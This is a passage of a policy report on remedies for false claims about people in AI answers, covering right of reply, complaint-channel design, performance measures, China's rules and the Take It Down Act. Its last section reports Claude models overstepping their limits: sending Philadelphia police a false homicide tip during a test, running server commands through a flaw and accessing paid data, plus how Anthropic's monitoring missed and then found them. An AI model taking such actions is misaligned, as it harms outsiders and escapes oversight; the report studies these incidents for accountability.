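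Time limits would also need to change. France's three-month limit runs from when the text becomes available, but an outsider may not hear of an AI answer until much later. It would be fairer to start the period when the outsider finds out, or to restart it with each new answer, as in Brazil, where the 60-day limit runs from each publication.

A German press rule would transfer well to AI errors. If a news website has already deleted the false text, it must keep the reply online for as long as the original was there. An AI company could keep a notice in place for as long as the error had been appearing. If its logs showed that an accusation had appeared from March to August, the notice would stay for six months after the fix.

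### Proposals and existing models for a notice

Nobody seems to have published a detailed plan for a right of reply in AI answers, but some proposals and working systems come close.

The law professor Frank Pasquale proposed something similar for search engines in the 2000s. He wanted a person harmed by a search result for their own name to be able to have an asterisk placed beside it, linking to their reply. In 2007 Google News briefly tried a version of this. People mentioned in a story could send in a comment, and Google showed it next to the article after checking who had sent it.

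Credit records offer a model that has lasted much longer. If an American disputes an entry and the credit agency doesn't change it, the person can add a short statement, which the agency may limit to 100 words. Later reports containing the entry must note the dispute and include the statement or a summary. People in the UK can add a notice of up to 200 words. An American can also ask the agency to tell recent recipients that an entry is now disputed or deleted, so people who have already seen it learn of the change. These remedies rely on the agency keeping one file for each person and knowing who bought each report. An AI company has no fixed file to correct and often doesn't know the reader's name.

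The GDPR contains a limited version of the same idea, as it lets people have incomplete data completed, including by adding their own statement. This would suit an AI answer that mentions someone's arrest but not their acquittal. It would work less well for an invented arrest, because the person would want the claim removed.

Other proposals would make the company responsible for checking or blocking claims instead of publishing replies. The American law professor Eugene Volokh suggested in 2023 that AI companies could block a specific false claim after someone reports it. Oster and Busch want German law to create a separate category for AI search engines. The duties they propose include naming and linking sources, and appointing someone in Germany to receive legal documents, which would make complaints easier to deliver. They don't list a right of reply among the main duties. They also think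 the Digital Services Act's procedures for reporting illegal content should apply to AI search in some form.

Notices meant to correct a claim can themselves be wrong. On X, users write Community Notes, which X displays under posts that may mislead readers. *Fact-check?* (2026) examines notes that X displayed under posts whose central claim an independent fact-checker had judged accurate. In its classification, such a note could be reasonable if it added missing context, but it could also wrongly deny a true claim. A reply in an AI answer carries a greater risk of this error, because the person it concerns has an obvious interest in the result.

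A dishonest trader could use a reply to deny real convictions. German courts can refuse an obviously untrue reply, but somebody has to check it first. If the AI company checks replies, the procedure becomes much slower. Without a check, the company would have to label the reply very clearly as one person's statement, and readers may miss that label, as they often miss warnings about AI errors.

### A reply in every answer about a dentist

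Suppose an AI search engine sometimes falsely states that Clara Brandt, a dentist in Kassel, has lost her licence. Over six months, 2,000 answers mention her, and 200 of them contain this claim.

She complains. The company filters its answers, which reduces the error from 10% to 1%, and adds her reply to every answer that names her:

"Clara Brandt states: I have held my licence to practise since 2009. No authority has suspended or withdrawn it."

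Below her reply, the company adds that the words are hers and that it hasn't checked them. This follows the German model, in which the reply contains only facts and the company distances itself from the reply without changing the text.

In the next six months, another 2,000 people ask about her, and 20 of them receive the accusation. Suppose 10 of the 200 earlier readers also ask again and now get an answer without the accusation. The reply reaches these 30 people, who have a reason to see it. It also reaches 1,980 people who haven't seen the accusation and may wonder why a dentist is defending her licence. The other 190 earlier readers don't see the reply.

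A direct message would work better for the earlier readers. If 120 of the 200 were signed in, the company could send each of them a correction. That is four times as many people as the reply usefully reached, and nobody else would learn about the accusation.

The company could instead show the reply only when an answer contains the accusation. If its checking software found 16 of the 20 false answers, 16 readers would see the accusation with the reply, and four would see only the accusation. But if the software can recognise the accusation, the company can remove it. For an invented claim like this one, a reply is useful mainly when blocking has failed.

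A reply makes more sense when the claim has a real source and nobody can easily tell who is right. Suppose a local newspaper accurately reports that a former patient accuses Brandt of overcharging. Brandt denies it, and no court has decided. Blocking every mention would hide a legitimate report, but changing nothing would give readers only the patient's side. If 100 of the 2,000 answers mention the dispute, the AI company could add one sentence with Brandt's denial to each of them. Those readers would get both sides, and the other 1,900 would read about her opening hours without learning of the dispute.

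## Building and judging a complaint channel

A working complaint channel can spare most people a lawsuit. The best-known standard for judging one is Principle 31 of the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which sets eight criteria for complaint procedures outside the courts. A procedure should be legitimate, accessible, predictable, equitable, transparent, compatible with human rights, a source of learning, and based on dialogue with the people it serves. The criteria don't legally bind companies, but they grew out of five pilot projects, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Piloting principles for effective company stakeholders grievance mechanisms* (2011).

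Under the Principles, people should be able to complain directly to a company without first trying another route or alleging a human rights abuse. The company must not use its channel to keep them out of court. Responding directly will often be the quickest way for technology companies to provide a remedy, according to *Designing and implementing effective company-based grievance mechanisms* (2021), a B-Tech paper from the UN human rights office (OHCHR).

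### From the first report to an interim block

The intake form should work without an account. Requiring one would reduce spam, but it would also exclude many affected people who don't have one, and a confirmation email can stop much of the spam. The form should ask for the false claim, the correct information, any evidence and the remedy the person wants, with an optional link to the chat. Staff should forward complaints that arrive at the wrong address, since the Munich court counted the publishers' email as notice even though Google had told them to use a form.

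The proof of identity a company needs depends on the remedy. If an AI invents a criminal conviction, the claim is false whoever reports it, so the company can block it without seeing a passport. The company needs stronger proof before it releases personal data or publishes a reply in someone's name. Checking everyone's identity at the start would be simpler, but it would put off people who already distrust the company.

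Next, someone has to decide which complaints are urgent. Handling them in order of arrival looks fair, but it would leave an invented rape conviction waiting behind a hundred wrong birthdays. The company could use three levels:

| Level | Examples | First substantive reply | Interim block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | An accusation of a violent or sexual crime, or an AI agent that is still deleting records | 24 hours | Yes, unless a reliable source supports the claim |
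| Serious | A false lawsuit, lost licence or insolvency | Three days | Yes, if the person sends some evidence |
| Ordinary | A wrong birthday or job title | 14 days | No |

These time limits are suggestions. The GDPR's one-month limit still applies to individuals in the EU.

An interim block hides the disputed claim, or pauses the agent, while the company checks the complaint. Suppose 100 people complain about accusations that have no source, 90 of them are right, and each check takes ten days. Blocking all 100 claims immediately spares 90 people ten more days of a false accusation, but hides ten true statements for the same time. If the accusations come from court reports, most of the complaints may be wrong, and the company should check before blocking. Any block should cover the claim rather than the person's name, and should end automatically after, say, 14 days unless a reviewer renews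 it.

### Checking, fixing and testing

The fact check should start with the company's own sources. If none of them supports the accusation, the company should remove it without asking the person to prove it false. OpenAI says it can't independently investigate disputed facts, but any company can compare an answer with the pages it cites. *Working Group on Transnational Corporations* (2025), a summary of a UN expert group's report on AI, calls for shifting the burden of proof to AI providers.

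Complaints are harder to judge when a source supports the disputed claim. Removing the claim on request may hide accurate journalism, but if the newspaper made a mistake, the AI may repeat it in thousands of answers. The company can name the source in the answer, add the person's denial, and review the claim again if the newspaper corrects its article or a court rules.

The reviewer should then give the engineers a description of the false claim, not just the sentence in the screenshot, and ask for the narrowest fix that covers it. The complainant should have a say in whether the fix removes the claim or replaces it with the correct fact. Wolf River might prefer an answer that says no attorney general has sued it, while someone falsely accused of abuse may want no mention of the subject.

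Someone other than the engineer who made the fix should test it. For a critical claim, 300 independent answers without the error would put the error rate below about 1%. A minor error, such as a wrong job title, doesn't justify so many queries. The company should repeat the test after a month and after every major update.

### The reply, the appeal and the people who saw the error

A useful reply explains what the company checked, what it decided and what it changed. It might say, "We found no source for the claim that you lost your licence. We blocked it on 4 May, and none of 300 test answers since then contained it." A standard letter is cheaper, but the person who complained can't tell from it whether anyone read the complaint. The company may keep back details that would help someone get around a filter.

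An appeal should go to a person who had no part in the first decision. A second employee can do this quickly, but the commentary on Principle 31 says a company can't legitimately be the subject of complaints and also decide their outcome alone. It recommends reaching agreement through dialogue, and using an independent third party if someone has to rule. The out-of-court dispute bodies under the Digital Services Act probably can't hear cases about private chatbot answers, so a company would have to appoint an outside reviewer voluntarily. Website owners and journalists should also be able to appeal if a block hides their accurate work.

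When an AI system has made a serious false accusation, telling the people who saw it that it was wrong is worth the effort, but only if the person harmed agrees, because the message may remind people of the claim. The company can search its logs for the accounts that received the answer and send them a correction that doesn't repeat the details. For a minor error, such as a wrong job title, that search would intrude on users' privacy for little benefit.

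The last step is a public log of complaints. It could list the product, the type of error, the dates of the complaint and the fix, and the test result, without the person's name or the exact accusation. In a small town even these details may identify someone, so the company should group rare cases together. Governments have begun to publish similar information about their own systems. A 2025 United Nations report describes the register of algorithms that the Dutch government set up in 2022 after problems with a system for detecting benefit fraud. People can use a register to find out that a system exists, and a complaint log would also show them how often it goes wrong and what is done about it.

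### Measures an official can ask for

Principle 31 mostly describes a good procedure. A 2017 United Nations report notes that the Guiding Principles don't explain what counts as an effective remedy, so a company could run a polite, punctual channel that corrects nothing. An official therefore needs measures of results as well:

| Criterion | What to check | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | Whether anyone independent can overrule the company | Share of appeals upheld |
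| Accessible | Whether people without an account or a lawyer use the channel | Share of complainants without a lawyer |
| Predictable | Whether the company publishes time limits and keeps to them | Time to first substantive reply |
| Equitable | Whether complainants see the evidence behind a refusal | Success rates with and without a lawyer |
| Transparent | Whether complainants and the public learn what happens | Share of decisions with reasons, and published totals |
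| Compatible with human rights | Whether the harm stops without hiding true information | Time to fix, and share of blocks later reversed |
| A source of learning | Whether the company removes the causes of repeated errors | Recurrence rate |
| Based on dialogue | Whether people harmed helped design the channel | Share of complainants who received the remedy they asked for |

Each measure needs a strict definition, because otherwise a company can improve the figure without improving the channel. An automatic receipt shouldn't count as a substantive reply. Suppose 600 of 1,000 complainants receive an answer within two days and the other 400 never hear back. The median wait is at most two days, even if the company includes the people who never got an answer. An official should therefore also ask how long it took until 90% had an answer, which in this example never happened.

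Time to fix should run from the complaint until the system first passes a recurrence test. If the clock stops when an engineer closes the case, a fix that fails the next day still counts as a success.

The recurrence rate is the share of fixed errors that return within a set period, such as 90 days. The reported rate depends on how many queries the company uses to check each fix. If an error still appears in 5% of answers, a test of five queries has a 23% chance of finding it, and a test of 100 queries has a 99% chance. A company that barely tests could therefore report a lower rate than one that tests thoroughly. The official should ask for the number of queries alongside the rate.

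The share of appeals upheld is easy to misread. A high share may mean that first decisions are poor or that only people with strong cases appeal. A low share may mean that first decisions are good or that the appeal process fails to correct bad ones. YouTube's copyright system shows why the number of appeals also matters. YouTube reported 722 million automated copyright claims for the first half of 2021. Uploaders disputed about 3.7 million of these, or 0.5%, and won about 60% of the disputes. These figures don't show how many of the undisputed claims were wrong.

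An official can estimate how many complaints were wrongly refused by rechecking a random sample of all refusals, whether or not the person appealed. If 20 of 200 turn out to be wrong, the true share is probably between 6% and 15%.

If nearly all complainants have a lawyer, the channel is probably too difficult to use without one. But even if 90% have no lawyer, the channel could still favour the 10% who do. For example, the company might correct 80% of the errors that lawyers report and 30% of the others. Lawyers may bring stronger cases, so the comparison should be between complaints with similar seriousness and evidence.

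Officials could test the channel without relying on the company's records by having 40 people send complaints, half about real errors and half asking the company to hide true facts. The first half would show how many errors the company corrects, and the second how easily it can be misled. Using 40 people would also avoid the main weakness of the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test, which relied on a single account.

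### China's rules and the Take It Down Act

China has required public generative AI services to run complaint channels since 15 August 2023. Under Article 15 of its interim rules, a company must provide a convenient way to complain, publish its procedure and time limits, deal with complaints promptly and report the result. Article 14 requires a company that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem by means such as further training, and inform the authorities.

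An April 2023 draft would have given companies three months to train their models not to generate reported content again. The final version has no such deadline. Dropping it was probably realistic, because training often fails to remove a claim in all its wordings, but nobody now has to show by any date that an error has stopped.

On paper, the Chinese rules meet several of the criteria in Principle 31, particularly predictability. But they don't require companies to publish how many complaints they receive or uphold, so it's hard to know how the channels work in practice. The rules also ban content that the government considers a threat to state power or national unity. A channel that removes false accusations effectively can be used to remove political criticism just as effectively, so its independence matters as much as its speed.

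The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, is narrower and stricter. It covers intimate images published without the consent of the person they show, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host user content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies.

| | China's interim rules | Take It Down Act |
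|---|---|---|
| What a person can complain about | Content from public generative AI services | Intimate images on platforms for user content |
| Time limit | The company sets and publishes its own | 48 hours |
| Duty to prevent repeats | Yes, including through further training | Only for known identical copies |
| Appeal within the procedure | None specified | None specified |
| Enforcement | The internet regulator and other authorities | The Federal Trade Commission |

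Evidence on compliance with the 48-hour limit is thin, partly because the Act doesn't require platforms to publish their response times. An experiment before the Act suggests that a legal procedure can make a large difference. In 2024 Li Qiwei and colleagues posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X. They reported half as copyright infringement, for which US law has a takedown procedure, and half under X's own rules on nudity without consent. X removed all 25 images in the copyright group within 25 hours and none of the others in more than three weeks. The test was small and covered one platform, but both groups contained the same kind of images and differed only in how they were reported.

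The Act wouldn't help Wolf River, because it doesn't cover text. Its deadline would also be hard to apply to false statements. A reviewer can usually see that an image is intimate, but may need days to check whether a regulator has sued a company. A 48-hour limit would make more sense for the interim block than for the final decision.

### Should a notice create a legal duty?

Under Eugene Volokh's 2023 proposal, an AI company would be liable if it learned that its system was making a specific false and defamatory claim and didn't take reasonable steps to block it. That rule fits the American actual malice test, and it would give the company a reason to read its complaints.

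Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley also opposed blanket immunity for AI companies in the same year. They were more cautious about what should replace it, because legal responsibility can depend on how a system works, and the rules will influence how companies design them. For example, if a company's duty begins when it learns of an error, it could be encouraged to make its complaint form hard to find. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring a public address for notices and treating anything sent there as received.

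A company might also block every claim that anyone complains about, since blocking costs less than a lawsuit. This is a serious objection when the claim comes from a newspaper or a court record. It is much weaker when the system invented the accusation, because blocking it doesn't silence a journalist or witness. A sensible duty would therefore require the person complaining to provide evidence and the company to take reasonable steps, and it would give stronger protection to claims that have a source. It couldn't require a perfect block, since an accusation can return in new words even after a careful fix.

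Complaints from individuals rarely reveal why an error happens. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2025 that outside researchers should be able to report flaws in AI systems the way security researchers report software bugs. They want a standard report form, company programmes that accept many kinds of flaw, legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and a shared centre to pass reports to every company affected.

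This could help in cases like Wolf River's and the Munich publishers', where Google's system seems to have attached a company's name to accusations against other companies. Google might respond to each complaint with a separate block, but a researcher who tested several hundred company names could show that the confusion was systematic. Other AI companies could then check their own systems for it.

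Companies could object that open programmes would attract many poor reports, and that legal protection might shelter people trying to misuse a system. A standard form with reproducible examples would reduce the first problem, and the protection could be limited to researchers who avoid unnecessary harm. Flaw reporting still wouldn't replace individual complaints, since someone falsely accused of murder by a search system can't wait for it to be redesigned.

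### False complaints and over-blocking

A channel that removes statements on request will attract people who want to hide the truth. Copyright takedowns show how common bad requests can be. Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield found in 2016 that nearly 30% of a sample of automated takedown requests, most of them to Google Search, were of questionable validity. In about one case in 25, the content clearly didn't match the work the sender claimed to own. Many of these may have been mistakes by software.

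Others are deliberate. In 2020 The Wall Street Journal found hundreds of cases in which people had used apparently false copyright claims to remove unfavourable articles from Google's results. Some copied a news article to a blog, backdated the copy and then accused the newspaper of theft. After its own review, Google restored more than 52,000 links.

Requests to remove search results under Europe's "right to be forgotten" are a closer comparison, because a reviewer has to weigh a person's interests against the public's. A 2019 study by Google researchers and others covered requests to remove 3.2 million web addresses over five years. Google removed fewer than half of those addresses. 1,000 requesters accounted for 16% of the requests. The high refusal rate doesn't prove that requesters were dishonest, since the information was often true and reviewers were deciding whether it should still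 appear under the person's name.

The damage from abuse depends on the number of dishonest complaints as well as the reviewers' accuracy. Suppose reviewers correctly accept 95% of genuine complaints and wrongly accept 20% of dishonest ones. With 900 genuine complaints and 100 dishonest ones, they correct 855 errors and hide 20 true statements. If reputation firms send 2,000 dishonest complaints, the same reviewers hide 400 true statements, almost a third of everything they block. AI makes such complaints easy to write, as the suspected flood of generated complaints to IPSO in 2026 suggests.

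The company can require senders to confirm that their complaints are true. It can also check documents with the authority that issued them and look more closely at complaints from people who have misled it before. It shouldn't reject complaints just because they came through an agency or look machine-written, since people with little education or poor English may need that help. If a block affects an identifiable article, the company should tell the publisher, who is often best placed to show that the complaint is false. Digital rights groups have criticised the Take It Down Act for lacking such safeguards. Unlike US copyright law, the Act has no procedure for the uploader to contest a removal and no specific penalty for a false request.

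### The false murder tip in Philadelphia

Even a well-designed complaint form can't help someone who doesn't know that an AI system caused the problem. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages as part of a test. Its instructions banned logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

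The tip said the sender had seen "someone matching the description" near a named street. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that the page contained no description of the killer. The model left the name and contact fields empty, so the police had no obvious way to trace the message to Anthropic. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them, and then found it in the website's records.

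| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police, by their account | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

According to Anthropic's own report, the company shared the finding on 8 October, after finishing a technical review. Either way, almost nine-tenths of the delay came before the company knew about the tip. Better monitoring could have shortened the delay by over two months, and faster notification by little more than a week.

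The police called the delay unacceptable. The known practical harm was small because the website had marked the tip as spam and nobody forwarded it to homicide investigators. For Anthropic, this was luck. If the tip had reached a detective, the police could have spent 81 days looking for a witness who didn't exist, or questioned someone who lived on that street. The victim's family might have heard about a new lead. The delay also left Anthropic without a reason to close the gap in its instructions during those 72 days.

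The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude models ran commands on a server through a software flaw or accessed data that normally requires a fee. Anthropic notified the government agencies involved and judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. It didn't name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Withholding the names is reasonable for security, but people who depend on those organisations can't find out whether an incident concerned them. Anthropic also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

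Finding such errors takes a lot of searching. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an earlier search for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. It covered about 141,000 records of the model's work and found three incidents, but missed a set of records of work done with internet access. Staff noticed the gap while preparing records for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged, and found no other incidents as severe.

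Anthropic published those results on 9 September, almost three weeks before it discovered the false tip. The larger scan may not have included that test, or it may have missed a form submission because it was designed to find break-ins. A company that wants to find harm to outsiders therefore has to search for ordinary actions too, such as messages sent, forms submitted and records changed.

Anthropic could also make its agents easier to trace. If the agent had identified itself and its operator in the form it submitted, with a reference number and a contact address, the Philadelphia police could have reported the tip to Anthropic the next morning. This wouldn't work for an agent that ignores its instructions, so the company would still need to keep its own record of every submission. Bot Mutiny reports that Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed Anthropic's disclosure but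 said it showed the need for independent verification. An outside auditor could compare a sample of the agents' submissions with the incidents the company had disclosed, and check how long the company took to tell each affected organisation.
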